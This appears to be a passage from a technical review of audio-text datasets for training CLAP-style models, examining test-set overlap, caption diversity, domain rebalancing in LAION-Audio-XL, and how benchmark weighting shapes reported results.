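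The makers of AudioCaps deliberately balanced it somewhat by taking at most 2,000 clips from each AudioSet category, according to *SONICCAPS* (Lahrichi, Ferras and colleagues, 2026). MetaCLIP limits common words in a similar way. Clotho has 6,974 clips according to *Bridging Language Gaps in Audio-Text Retrieval* (2024), but 1,045 of them belong to a test set without public captions.

*Audio-Language Datasets of Scenes and Events* (Wijngaard, Formisano and colleagues, 2024) surveys 69 datasets, of which 23 use YouTube and 21 use Freesound. The survey processed 18.8 million audio-text pairs, but only 6.9 million remained after it excluded datasets that overlap with or derive from others. New audio datasets therefore often consist of new captions for existing recordings.

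As with the image corpora, some links have stopped working, and 18% of AudioSet's clips were unavailable by March 2024. Wijngaard and colleagues list 36,706 clips for AudioCaps, while *Estimated Audio-Caption Correspondences Improve Language-Based Audio Retrieval* (2024) lists 51,308.

### Why AudioCaps scores are rarely zero-shot

Some training sets contain test clips. Wijngaard and colleagues cite a finding that 17.6% of AudioCaps and 89% of Clotho overlap with WavCaps. *Omni-Embed-Audio* (2026) checked only the test clips and found 173 of AudioCaps' 975 (17.7%) and 638 of Clotho's 1,045 (61.0%) in WavCaps. The 61.0% figure is a minimum, because the paper matched clips by file name and Clotho's makers had probably renamed some files.

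Wu and colleagues removed such clips before training, but many similar ones remained. Of the 27 audio-language models in the survey, 21 trained on AudioCaps' training clips, and AudioSet supplies two million more clips from the same source. Wijngaard and colleagues recommend calling a test "weak zero-shot" when its data share an origin with the training data. One of their examples is testing on AudioCaps after training on Auto-ACD, which recaptions AudioSet and another YouTube collection.

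Wu and colleagues showed how much the source matters by training the same model design on successively larger corpora and testing how well it found clips from captions.

| Training data | AudioCaps, recall at 1, % | Clotho, recall at 1, % |
|---|---|---|
| AudioCaps and Clotho | 36.7 | 12.0 |
| the same plus LAION-Audio-630K | 32.7 | 15.6 |
| the same plus AudioSet, with generated captions | 36.1 | 16.1 |

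Adding LAION-Audio-630K, about 630,000 pairs from other websites, lowered the AudioCaps score by 4 points but raised the Clotho score by 3.6, so testing on AudioCaps alone would have made the extra variety look harmful. Adding AudioSet then recovered most of the loss on AudioCaps. Batch size grew along with the corpus, so data may not explain every difference, but the pattern fits Wu and colleagues' explanation that LAION-Audio-630K made the training data less like AudioSet.

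A model can also benefit from AudioSet through its audio encoder, even if its captioned corpus contains no AudioSet clips. *Revisiting Audio-language Pretraining for Learning General-purpose Audio Representation* (Tseng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared an audio encoder trained from random weights with one pretrained to classify AudioSet's sounds. After contrastive training on the same captions, the pretrained encoder had higher recall at 1 on AudioCaps (42.8% against 39.3%) and on MusicCaps (29.4% against 27.4%), whose clips also come from AudioSet. It did worse on ParaSpeechCaps (60.6% against 63.2%), which describes speaking styles and uses other recordings. The two models trained for different numbers of steps, and the second also had a pretrained text encoder, so the AudioSet training may account for only part of these differences.

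Similar problems affect zero-shot classification. The clips in ESC-50, a test of 50 types of everyday sound, come from Freesound, which also supplies most of WavCaps. *Text-Prompted CLAP* (2026) prints in grey the scores that do not meet a strict zero-shot standard.

### Unique tokens in ACAVCaps

In *ACAVCAPS*, Niu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to broaden the range of both sounds and descriptions. They took 13,000 hours of audio from ACAV100M, a large video collection, and used a classifier to send each clip to specialised programs for speech, music or other sounds. These programs extracted details such as the words spoken, the tempo or the amount of echo. A language model then combined the details into three captions in different styles for each scene or event.

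The resulting 4.7 million pairs contain 76,700 unique tokens (words or pieces of words), while a combination of four earlier datasets has 6.0 million pairs but only 47,600. Niu and colleagues trained a captioning model on each dataset, froze it, and trained a small connecting layer for each new task. Higher scores are better on all tests except speech errors, where lower is better.

| Training captions | Unique tokens | English speech errors, % | Everyday sounds (VGGSound), % | Instruments, % | Emotion in speech, % |
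|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-ACD | 20,300 | 54.6 | 22.5 | 46.1 | 24.1 |
| AudioSetCaps | 20,900 | 51.6 | 22.4 | 67.0 | 17.6 |
| WavCaps | 23,100 | 54.3 | 21.2 | 69.1 | 19.9 |
| Sound-VECaps | 42,700 | 51.8 | 22.9 | 45.0 | 20.3 |
| all four combined | 47,600 | 41.5 | 34.6 | 44.0 | 19.8 |
| ACAVCaps | 76,700 | 19.7 | 20.4 | 64.7 | 28.9 |

Niu and colleagues attribute the better transfer mainly to the richer vocabulary, but their results only partly support this. ACAVCaps gave the lowest accuracy of the six on everyday sounds, 14 points below the combined set. On instruments, WavCaps did much better than Sound-VECaps despite having just over half as many unique tokens.

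The speech recogniser in the ACAVCaps captioning program explains the large gain on speech more directly. It lets captions draw on what people say, while earlier captions usually state only that someone is speaking. Transcribed words may also account for many of the extra tokens. If so, those tokens help speech recognition by covering a new domain, and their benefit is little evidence about whether varied wording helps in general.

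ACAVCaps also scored much higher on a caption-writing test, 60.9 against 36.6 for the combined set. But Niu and colleagues built that test with essentially the same captioning method as ACAVCaps, so part of the gain may reflect a match in style. They did not measure AudioCaps recall, and because their models generate captions, the results may not carry over to contrastive training.

Unique-token counts are also a crude measure of coverage. Captions that mention a dog, a hound and a puppy add three tokens but may describe the same bark. A token that occurs once counts as much as one that occurs a million times, so the total doesn't measure balance. Counting methods also differ. Tseng and colleagues found 18,372 unique words in WavCaps, while Wijngaard and colleagues' survey lists 43,802. The survey gives the same figure for Auto-ACD, so one of the two entries is probably a copying error.

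### Ten million captions from eight datasets

Tseng and colleagues combined eight existing datasets into CaptionStew, which has 10.7 million captions for 9.3 million clips of speech, music and other sounds. They measured the variety of its captions with Distinct-n, the number of distinct n-word sequences in a text divided by the total number of n-word sequences. The captions "a man speaks" and "a man laughs" have six words in total, four of them distinct, so Distinct-1 is 0.67. The captions have four two-word sequences, three of them distinct, so Distinct-2 is 0.75.

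| Captions | Unique words | Words per caption | Distinct-2 | Distinct-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioCaps | 5,572 | 8.5 | 0.113 | 0.519 |
| WavCaps | 18,372 | 7.8 | 0.184 | 0.646 |
| JamendoMaxCaps (music) | 27,906 | 63.3 | 0.026 | 0.153 |
| ParaSpeechCaps (speaking style) | 4,060 | 28.5 | 0.015 | 0.112 |
| CaptionStew | 56,586 | 32.2 | 0.080 | 0.401 |
| CC12M (images) | 366,175 | 17.0 | 0.486 | 0.927 |

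CC12M has a similar number of captions to CaptionStew but more than six times as many unique words. Combining datasets enlarged the vocabulary but left the phrasing repetitive. Distinct-n also tends to fall as a text gets longer, because phrases recur, so CaptionStew's long captions lower its score. But length cannot explain the whole gap between audio and image captions, since WavCaps has shorter captions than CC12M and still scores much lower.

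Tseng and colleagues tested the effect of scale by training on nested sets of 400,000, 1 million, 4 million and about 10 million pairs. Most tasks improved with more data, but emotion and instrument recognition improved less than others. The researchers suggest that repetitive captions may be partly responsible. The speech and music captions are the most repetitive in the table, but no experiment changed the wording while keeping the recordings fixed. CaptionStew also has far fewer music clips than general sound clips, which could limit progress on instruments too.

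The wider corpus helped most on domains that earlier models covered poorly. One of the earlier models in this comparison, the AudioSetCaps model, was trained mainly on YouTube clips with generated captions.

| Test, recall at 1 for finding clips | AudioSetCaps model, % | CaptionStew model, % |
|---|---|---|
| AudioCaps | 49.7 | 44.4 |
| MusicCaps | 13.4 | 22.4 |
| ParaSpeechCaps | 0.8 | 29.6 |

CaptionStew includes training data from all three collections, so these results don't measure how well the model handles an unfamiliar source. They do show that a model with excellent AudioCaps recall can fail almost completely at finding a voice from its description.

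Tseng and colleagues also trained caption-generating models on the same data. When the models were trained from random weights, a simple classifier identified 46.7% of speakers using the contrastive model's vectors and 33.4% using the caption generator's. The caption generator gained slightly more from additional data. The type of training can therefore change which corpus looks best, which is another reason not to apply the ACAVCaps results directly to CLAP.

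### Many captions for the same recording

Lahrichi and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of wording. Their SonicCaps dataset has about 15 million captions for 700,000 clips from Freesound, AudioCaps, BBC Sound Effects and AudioSet. Qwen3-Omni, a model that processes sound and text, wrote about 24 captions per clip: one detailed description, ten rephrasings, ten short phrases and three tags. For a recording of someone turning pages, the captions range from a full sentence to "page turning sound" and the single word "book".

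They then trained CLAP models on the same recordings but drew the captions from different mixtures of the original and new text. To measure the variety of a mixture, they used

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{N_i}\right)$$

where p_i is the probability of choosing caption source i and N_i is the number of captions that source offers for each clip. The result is the effective number of captions per clip, just as exp(H) gives the effective number of concepts. If a model draws half its captions from a source with one caption and half from a source with ten, the effective number is 2 × √10, or 6.3. It is below 11 because the single caption appears half the time.

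The table gives recall for finding the right clip. The commercial test uses 1,500 pairs from three private collections of sound effects.

| Captions used in training | Effective captions per clip | AudioCaps, recall at 5, % | AudioCaps, recall at 10, % | Commercial, recall at 5, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original only | 1.0 | 71.6 | 82.4 | 23.6 |
| new detailed description only | 1.0 | 71.1 | 84.2 | 23.0 |
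| 80% original, 20% detailed | 1.6 | 75.8 | 87.1 | 27.3 |
| original, detailed, short and tags | 8.0 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 31.1 |
| all five kinds equally | 15.6 | 79.5 | 91.3 | 32.4 |

In a listening test with 25 people, the new detailed descriptions scored higher than the human-written captions in AudioCaps, but a model trained only on the new descriptions did about as well at retrieval as one trained on the original captions. Mixing the two sources added about 4 points on both AudioCaps and the commercial test. Further variety added another 4 points on AudioCaps and 5 on the commercial test.

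The recordings stayed the same, so new sounds cannot explain these gains. However, the mixtures differ in their proportions of short phrases and tags as well as in the number of wordings. Short captions resemble the queries and class names used in tests, so a closer match in style may account for some of the benefit. Comparing ten detailed captions with ten captions of mixed length would help separate the two effects.

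The AudioCaps scores also come from models that trained on other AudioCaps clips. Results for zero-shot classification are less consistent. On ESC-50, accuracy rose from 68.9% with the original captions to 86.4% with all five kinds of caption, but the training data include recordings from Freesound, which is also the source of ESC-50. FoleyBench, which tests 81 categories of sound effect, has no overlap with the training data. The model trained only on detailed descriptions was the most accurate on it, at 9.7%, followed by 8.3% for all five kinds and 8.2% for the original captions. When the right answer only had to be among the top five, the model trained on all five kinds was slightly ahead, at 25.6% against 24.8%. Varied captions therefore improve retrieval, but it is uncertain whether they help models classify unfamiliar sounds.

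### Mixing speech, music and other sounds

Even varied captions cannot teach a model about kinds of audio that its corpus lacks. *GLAP* (Dinkel, Yan and colleagues, 2025) added speech, using about 440 million pairs of speech and transcripts but only 5.9 million pairs for music and other sounds. Sampling in proportion to these counts would have given music and other sounds 1.3% of the training examples. Dinkel and colleagues instead sampled equally from four groups: music and other sounds, English speech, Chinese speech, and speech in other languages.

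With this balancing, the model sees about 51 million examples of music and other sounds over the full 205 million training examples, or nearly nine passes over those pairs. With proportional sampling, it would have seen fewer than 3 million.

The next table compares the zero-shot accuracy of GLAP with that of two versions of the model by Wu and colleagues, one of which was also trained on speech and music.

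| Test | Original model, % | Version with speech and music, % | GLAP, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESC-50 (everyday sounds) | 91.0 | 89.3 | 88.8 |
| VocalSound (coughs, laughter and similar) | 79.3 | 64.5 | 75.1 |
| GTZAN (music genres) | 47.4 | 52.3 | 69.6 |
| CREMA-D (emotion in speech) | 18.3 | 20.7 | 20.5 |
| Fluent Speech Commands (spoken requests) | 0.3 | 0.4 | 75.6 |

GLAP can match speech to its words while keeping most of its ability to recognise everyday sounds. Its recall at 1 on AudioCaps was 41.7%, slightly above the best earlier model in the comparison, but on Clotho it was 1.8 points below the best. Training on 400,000 hours of speech barely helped it recognise emotion, a task with six options where random guessing would score 16.7%. Transcripts leave out tone of voice, so a model can train on many angry voices without learning to link them to the word "angry".

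Dinkel and colleagues did not retrain one model with different proportions of speech and sound, so their comparison also reflects differences in encoders and loss. They did vary the audio encoder while keeping the data fixed. They scored each model from 0 to 100, with more credit the higher the right clip ranked in the top ten. On AudioCaps, an encoder trained to classify AudioSet's sounds scored 58.6, and WavLM, an encoder trained on speech, scored 36.1. On Mandarin speech, the AudioSet encoder scored 70.6 and WavLM scored 96.3. An encoder's training before the contrastive stage can therefore affect AudioCaps scores more than the choice of captioned corpus.

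Speech remains a weakness for most CLAP models. In *MAEB* (2026), a large collection of audio tests, a CLAP model had the best ESC-50 score (90.5%). But CLAP models generally did worse on speech than the newer LCO-Embedding models, which recognised more than 96% of spoken commands.

### Counting sounds instead of words

Wijngaard and colleagues produced the closest thing to a concept count for audio. They used the language model Llama 3.2 to assign each caption to one of AudioSet's 200 most common categories. "Inside, small room" accounted for 21.6% of the captions, "Music" for 14.1% and "Male speech, man speaking" for 13.6%, while "Motorboat" accounted for only 239 captions.

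They measured each dataset's balance by dividing its entropy by the maximum possible for that number of categories, so a perfectly even spread scores 1. VGGSound, a set of YouTube clips that each have a short label, scored highest, at 0.72. With 200 categories, this corresponds to an effective number of about 45 categories.

The counts are too unreliable to show how often each sound occurs in the training data. Llama assigned "Male speech" about 31 times as often as it appears in AudioSet's own labels, and "Inside, small room" about 11 times as often. It could also assign only one category per caption, although many clips contain several sounds. The shares imply a total of nearly 15 million captions, more than twice the 6.9 million pairs left after removing overlapping datasets, so many recordings must be counted several times.

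The survey does not compare these counts with accuracy, and there seems to be no audio equivalent of the study in which Udandarao and colleagues related concept frequency to zero-shot results. Such a study could use AudioSet's ontology as its concept list and compare the counts with accuracy on each class of a test such as ESC-50. The audio encoder would need to start from random weights, because one already trained on AudioSet would recognise sounds that the captioned corpus rarely contains. The researchers would also have to count each recording once, even if it appears with different captions in several datasets.

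## LAION-Audio-XL: selecting and rebalancing 365 million audio-text pairs

In *LAION-AUDIO-XL*, Wijngaard, Förster and colleagues (2026) classified 1.28 billion clips by type of sound and used the results to decide which to keep, whereas most audio-text corpora combine whatever captioned recordings their makers could find. Speech fell from 75.3% of the clips to 44.8% of the final corpus, and music rose from 11.7% to 22.4%. In a separate test, making the shares of speech, music and other sound equal lowered the average score on MAEB-30, a set of 30 audio tasks, from 43.0% to 41.7%. But 18 of those tasks involve speech, so the average can fall even if a model improves on everything else. The paper's models, called CLAP2, kept improving on speech and music with more training, while their scores on other sounds levelled off early.

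### From 1.48 billion clips to 1.28 billion

About 80% of the raw clips come from YouTube videos with a Creative Commons licence. Wijngaard and colleagues cut 32.66 million videos at silent points into 1.18 billion clips of 5 to 120 seconds. They found another 141.5 million clips through links in Common Crawl, the web archive that MetaCLIP also uses, and took the rest from other websites and 316 academic datasets.

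Most of the duplicates were exact copies. Removing them cut 151.1 million clips, of which 73.6 million were copies of ten files. Matching acoustic fingerprints, which can identify a recording after compression or trimming, removed 1.2 million more. Semantic deduplication removed another 18.2 million. The researchers set a strict similarity threshold of 0.995 for this step because most of the less similar pairs they listened to were different recordings.

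They also removed recordings that appear in three audio benchmarks, MAEB, HEAR and MSEB. This avoids the kind of overlap that other researchers found between WavCaps and the Clotho test. However, the corpus still contains other clips from the datasets used in these benchmarks, including 4.2 million from Common Voice, 16,432 from FSDKaggle2019 and 12,426 from FLEURS. These three datasets each supply a MAEB-30 task, so those tasks do not measure how well CLAP2 handles an unfamiliar source.

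To classify the remaining clips, Wijngaard and colleagues built a tree of 4,416 sound categories under 11 top-level groups, such as speech, music, animals and transport. They merged the finest levels, which left 3,718 categories, and trained a small classifier to predict them. The training set had about 185,000 clips, an average of 50 per category, which language models had labelled from captions. The classifier chose the right top-level group for 85.6% of test clips. The researchers do not report its accuracy on the 3,718 categories, although protecting rare sounds depends on it.

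### How the selection rule works

The rule gives clip i the following probability of being kept:

$$p_i=g_i\,[\,r_i+(1-r_i)\,c_i\,w_i\,]$$

The first factor, g_i, is 1 for a valid clip and 0 otherwise. A valid clip lasts between 0.5 and 120 seconds, has at least one second of content and is not almost silent.

The second, r_i, is a minimum probability that protects rare kinds of sound. Within each category, the algorithm ranks clips by the classifier's confidence. It sets each clip's minimum to 1 if the confidence is at least 0.5 and to 0.3 otherwise, and stops once these minimums add up to 2,000. A category with 1,500 confident predictions therefore keeps all of them, while one with a million is guaranteed only 2,000. Over all 3,718 categories, this protects at most about 7.4 million clips.

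Other rules protect up to 50,000 clips for each predicted language, a million for each of six emotions and 500 for each animal species. The language rule could protect the most clips, since the language classifier has 4,017 labels.

The third factor, c_i, reduces the number of clips from large clusters of similar sounds:

$$c_i=\min\left(1,\frac{2^{14.5}}{n_{k(i)}}\right)$$

Here n_k(i) is the number of clips in the cluster, and 2 to the power 14.5 is about 23,170. The median cluster has 18,226 clips, so its c_i is 1 and it loses no clips. The largest has 95,813 clips, so its c_i is 0.24. If the mixture factor is 1, an unprotected clip in the largest cluster has a 24% chance of staying, and one with a minimum of 0.3 has a 47% chance (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.24).

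The mixture factor, w_i, reduces any domain that exceeds its budget. The budgets are 244.2 million clips for speech, 191.4 million for music and 224.4 million for everything else. When a domain is over budget, the algorithm cuts its largest categories first. Suppose three categories are expected to supply 100, 60 and 20 million unprotected clips, and the domain has to lose 60 million. The algorithm lowers the first two to 50 million each and leaves the third unchanged.

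Within a category, the formula first removes clips from YouTube and other large web collections. As printed, it also removes clips with existing captions before those without, and Wijngaard and colleagues do not explain why.

A fixed calculation turns each clip's identifier into a number between 0 and 1, and the clip stays if that number is below p_i. The researchers then dropped speech clips at random until 500 million clips remained. Finally, they kept only clips of 30 seconds or less, which left 366 million, which they round to 365 million.

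### Which clips the rule removed

The rule's domain budgets affected only speech. The pool had about 964 million speech clips, almost four times the speech budget. It had about 150 million music clips and 166 million clips of other sound, both below their budgets, so the mixture factor removed none of them.

The cluster factor is also weak, reducing a clip's chance of selection by a factor of about four at most. Cluster size is a poor guide to how common a sound is. The largest of the 65,536 clusters is only five times the size of the median, which suggests that k-means split common sounds across many clusters, as it did with Vo and colleagues' images. Wijngaard and colleagues did not merge similar clusters before sampling, a step used in DynamiCS. Common sounds such as traffic could therefore remain nearly as dominant among non-speech clips as they were on the web.

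The next table shows how the share of each domain changed. The shares for the 500-million selection are estimates from the rebalancing test, which made the domains equally common by skipping 40% of speech clips, 4% of other sounds and no music. The last column shows the effective number of domains, calculated as it was earlier for concepts, which would be 3 if all three domains were equally common.

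| Corpus | Speech, % | Music, % | Other sound, % | Effective number of domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| after deduplication, 1.28 billion | 75.3 | 11.7 | 13.0 | 2.07 |
| selection, 500 million | about 45 | about 27 | about 28 | 2.91 |
| LAION-Audio-XL, 366 million | 44.8 | 22.4 | 32.8 | 2.89 |
| rebalancing test | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 3.00 |

If these estimates are right, the selection kept about 23% of the speech, 90% of the music and 84% of the other sounds. The 30-second limit then lowered the music share, because music clips tend to be longer. Designed sound effects, such as those made for films and games, make up about half of the other sounds in the final corpus.

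Wijngaard and colleagues did not compare their rule with a random sample of the same size. A random sample of 500 million clips would have included about 376 million of speech and 58 million of music. Without a model trained on such a sample, we cannot tell how much of CLAP2's accuracy comes from the selection and how much from having far more data than earlier models.

### The rebalancing test

The rebalancing test is the study's only direct evidence about how the mix of domains affects performance. It compared two models of about 156 million parameters, each trained on 256 million samples from the 500-million selection, which includes clips of up to 120 seconds. The model trained on the original mixture averaged 43.0% on MAEB-30, and the one trained on equal shares of each domain averaged 41.7%.

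This test changed the balance much less than the original selection had. Equal shares raised the effective number of domains only from about 2.91 to 3, and speech fell from about 115 million training samples to 85 million. The result suggests that the last step towards an even mixture did not help on this benchmark, but it does not show whether the earlier, large cut in speech helped or hurt.

Wijngaard and colleagues did one run for each mixture. When they repeated small runs for another experiment, the standard deviation was between 0.1 and 0.4 points. If the larger models vary by similar amounts, a difference of 1.3 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

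A bigger problem is that speech counts for 60% of the MAEB-30 score, which averages over 18 speech tasks, 6 music tasks and 6 tasks on other sounds. The original mixture scored 40.2% on speech, 68.4% on music and 26.2% on other sounds, but there are no separate figures for the rebalanced model. If its speech score had fallen by 3.5 points while music and other sounds each gained 2, the MAEB-30 average would have fallen by 1.3 points, as it did, but an average that weighted the three domains equally would have risen by 0.2.

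The weighting comes partly from how El Assadi and colleagues built the *MAEB* benchmark. They started with 98 tasks, dropped those that ranked models much as another task did, and preferred tasks with more languages. These rules save computing time, but multilingual tasks are nearly always speech tasks. Environmental and animal sounds made up a third of the tasks in a breakdown of 94 of the original 98, while other sounds make up a fifth of the final 30. The final set excludes familiar tests such as ESC-50 classification and AudioCaps retrieval.

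Clip length mattered more than domain balance in these experiments. With the same number of samples, leaving out clips longer than 30 seconds raised the MAEB-30 average from 43.0% to 47.1% and cut compute by a factor of 3.5. Scores rose by 5.6 points on speech and 3.9 points on music, but stayed at about 26% on other sounds.

### CLAP2's lead by domain

The five CLAP2 models have between 27 million and 340 million parameters. Both encoders in each model started from random weights, so any advantage comes from this corpus and its captions, not from pretraining on AudioSet. Each model trained on 1.024 billion samples, or nearly three passes over the corpus.

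The table compares two of them with four other models. GLAP is the model by Dinkel and colleagues that learned from speech transcripts. TP-CLAP, from *Text-Prompted CLAP*, has a basic version trained on only 601,000 audio-caption pairs. LCO-Embedding is a much larger model adapted from a language model. All scores are percentages, and the last column is the unweighted average of the three domains.

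| Model | Parameters | Speech | Music | Other sound | MAEB-30 average | Average with equal domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAP2-L | 340 million | 54.6 | 76.2 | 27.9 | 53.6 | 52.9 |
| CLAP2-XXS | 27 million | 46.0 | 69.2 | 23.9 | 46.2 | 46.4 |
| LCO-Embedding-Omni-7B | 7.7 billion | 54.8 | 73.7 | 29.7 | 53.5 | 52.7 |
| GLAP | 855 million | 42.4 | 69.6 | 23.4 | 44.1 | 45.1 |
| MS-CLAP 2023 | 160 million | 29.2 | 68.0 | 30.9 | 37.3 | 42.7 |
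| TP-CLAP | 198 million | 28.6 | 67.0 | 33.3 | 37.2 | 43.0 |

CLAP2-L leads TP-CLAP by 16.4 points on the MAEB-30 average, but by 9.9 points if the domains count equally. Speech contributes 15.6 of the 16.4 points. Music adds 1.8, and other sounds subtract 1.1 because TP-CLAP is 5.4 points ahead there.

The large gap on speech clearly comes from coverage. TP-CLAP's captions describe sounds and music, while CLAP2's corpus includes more than 160 million speech clips in many languages. On FLEURS, which has recordings in 102 languages, CLAP2-L found the right recording for 59.4% of the written sentences. *MAEB* reports that even the best earlier CLAP model scored below 3% on that test for most languages.

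TP-CLAP's lead on other sounds is harder to trace, because Wijngaard and colleagues give individual task scores only for CLAP2. These are the six tasks, with scores in per cent:

| Task | XXS | XS | S | M | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clotho, finding clips | 28.3 | 31.1 | 31.2 | 31.6 | 30.9 |
| MACS (city scenes), finding clips | 18.3 | 18.1 | 17.8 | 18.6 | 20.1 |
| UrbanSound8K, finding clips | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
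| BirdCLEF, classifying birdsong | 31.4 | 39.4 | 41.8 | 42.9 | 42.6 |
| vehicle sounds, clustering | 3.1 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| FSDKaggle2019, labelling sounds | 61.5 | 70.0 | 71.4 | 71.1 | 70.2 |

TP-CLAP was trained on the Clotho and MACS training sets, which probably raises its scores on those two tasks. *Text-Prompted CLAP* reports that the model ranks the right Clotho clip first for 21.3% of captions. CLAP2-L ranks the right clip in its top five for only 30.9%, and because recall at 5 is normally much higher than recall at 1, its recall at 1 is probably below TP-CLAP's.

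Clustering could also explain part of the lead. TP-CLAP averages 23.0% on the benchmark's three clustering tasks, compared with 10.0% for CLAP2-L, but only one of the three uses vehicle sounds. UrbanSound8K cannot add much to the lead if other models also score near 1% on it.

### Why scores on other sounds level off

Wijngaard and colleagues trained all five model sizes on between 1 million and 1.024 billion samples and fitted this curve to the error, which is 100% minus the score:

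$$\text{error}(C)=A\,(C+B)^{-\alpha}+E$$

C is the compute used for training, E is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, and A, B and α are fitted constants. With the largest budgets, each doubling of compute added about 1.8 points to the MAEB-30 average.

Speech scores barely changed at first, then improved steadily up to the largest compute budget. Music scores improved throughout, while scores for other sounds levelled off at about 1.4% of the compute used for CLAP2-L. The smallest model would reach that point after about 190 million samples, or half a pass over the corpus, so repeated clips cannot have caused the plateau.

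The test design partly explains the low retrieval scores. UrbanSound8K has ten classes, and MAEB's retrieval version seems to contain about 5,100 clips, or roughly 510 per class. If only one clip counts as correct for each query, a model that recognised every class perfectly would still have to guess which of 510 similar clips was meant. Its recall at 5 would be about 1%, close to the 0.8–0.9% that all the CLAP2 models reach. TP-CLAP is 82.2% accurate at classifying UrbanSound8K clips, so the sounds are not unusually difficult.

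The vehicle clustering scores are also low and change little with model size. These two tasks make up a third of the average for other sounds. Without them, the averages from the smallest model to the largest are 34.9%, 39.7%, 40.6%, 41.1% and 41.0%, so the plateau remains even on the four tasks with room for improvement.

Results on other benchmarks also suggest a weakness in the CLAP2 models. HEAR tests audio vectors without using text. On its sound tasks, the CLAP2 models score between 71.2% and 73.5%, and larger models don't consistently score higher. TP-CLAP scores 72.2%, although it trained on a tiny fraction of the number of pairs. On two environmental-sound scores from MSEB, CLAP2-L averages 38.6%, while the earlier model by Wu and colleagues averages 58.6%.

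This may be because LAION-Audio-XL covers the wrong sources for these tests. YouTube supplies 86% of the corpus, while the tests rely heavily on Freesound, which provides Clotho's recordings and many of those in FSDKaggle2019. The researchers collected 979,059 clips directly from Freesound, but only 84,026 are in the final corpus under that name, though some of the others may be there as part of other datasets. Models trained mainly on Freesound and AudioSet would have an advantage on such tests even with a less varied corpus. A shortage of sound clips is an unlikely explanation, because LAION-Audio-XL has about 120 million clips that are neither speech nor music, nearly 300 times as many as the whole of WavCaps.

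Captions are another possible cause. Two audio-language models, Qwen3-Omni and MOSS-Audio, each captioned half of the clips in the 500-million selection that had no caption, which made up 94% of it. They generated a short and a long caption for each clip, using instructions that included the classifiers' predictions. If a caption says only "a vehicle passes", the contrastive loss does little to train the audio encoder to distinguish a bus from a lorry. Errors in the predicted labels could also pass into the captions.

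In 400,000 tokens of long captions, MOSS-Audio used 16,613 different words and Qwen3-Omni used 6,619. Wijngaard and colleagues did not train separate CLAP2 models on each captioner's output, so they did not test whether this difference matters. Models trained on short captions, long captions and an equal mix scored 23.9%, 23.4% and 24.6% on other sounds, but they treat differences of this size as random variation.

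The available results suggest that the tests account for part of the plateau, and coverage and captions are plausible causes of the rest. Adding more Freesound recordings with the same captioners would check the effect of coverage, and recaptioning the same clips in more detail would check the effect of captions.

### Comparing coverage in images and sound

A model that learns from both pictures and sound would make it easier to compare coverage in the two. In *Pushing the Frontier of Audiovisual Perception with Large-Scale Multimodal Correspondence Learning*, Vyas, Chang and colleagues (2026) built such a model, PE-AV, which places audio, video and text in the same embedding space. They point out that earlier such models combined paired datasets of very different sizes, which can hurt performance on the less represented kinds of data, especially non-speech audio.

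To make training captions, the researchers ran one captioning program on the video and two on the sound. A language model then wrote separate captions for each clip's picture, its sound, and the two together. The picture helps identify ambiguous sounds, such as a machine's low hum that could be mistaken for crickets. For some clips, the researchers also replaced the audio caption with a transcript, which improved speech retrieval without harming other tasks.

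Captions like these would let researchers count how often the same concepts appear in pictures and in sounds. The two counts could differ even for the same clip, since a video of a surfer may show a surfboard while its soundtrack contains only waves and voices. Comparing each count with accuracy on matching image and audio tests would show whether coverage matters equally for both.

Some existing measures work on both image-text and audio-text corpora, but they are limited. For example, Distinct-2, which Tseng and colleagues applied to both, measures variety in the captions' wording, not the range of things seen or heard.

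Semantic deduplication also works on both images and audio. It removed 37% of LAION-440M's images but only 1.4% of the clips it compared for LAION-Audio-XL. These shares can't be used to compare how repetitive the two datasets were, because the encoders and similarity thresholds differed and the audio pool had already lost more than 150 million exact copies.
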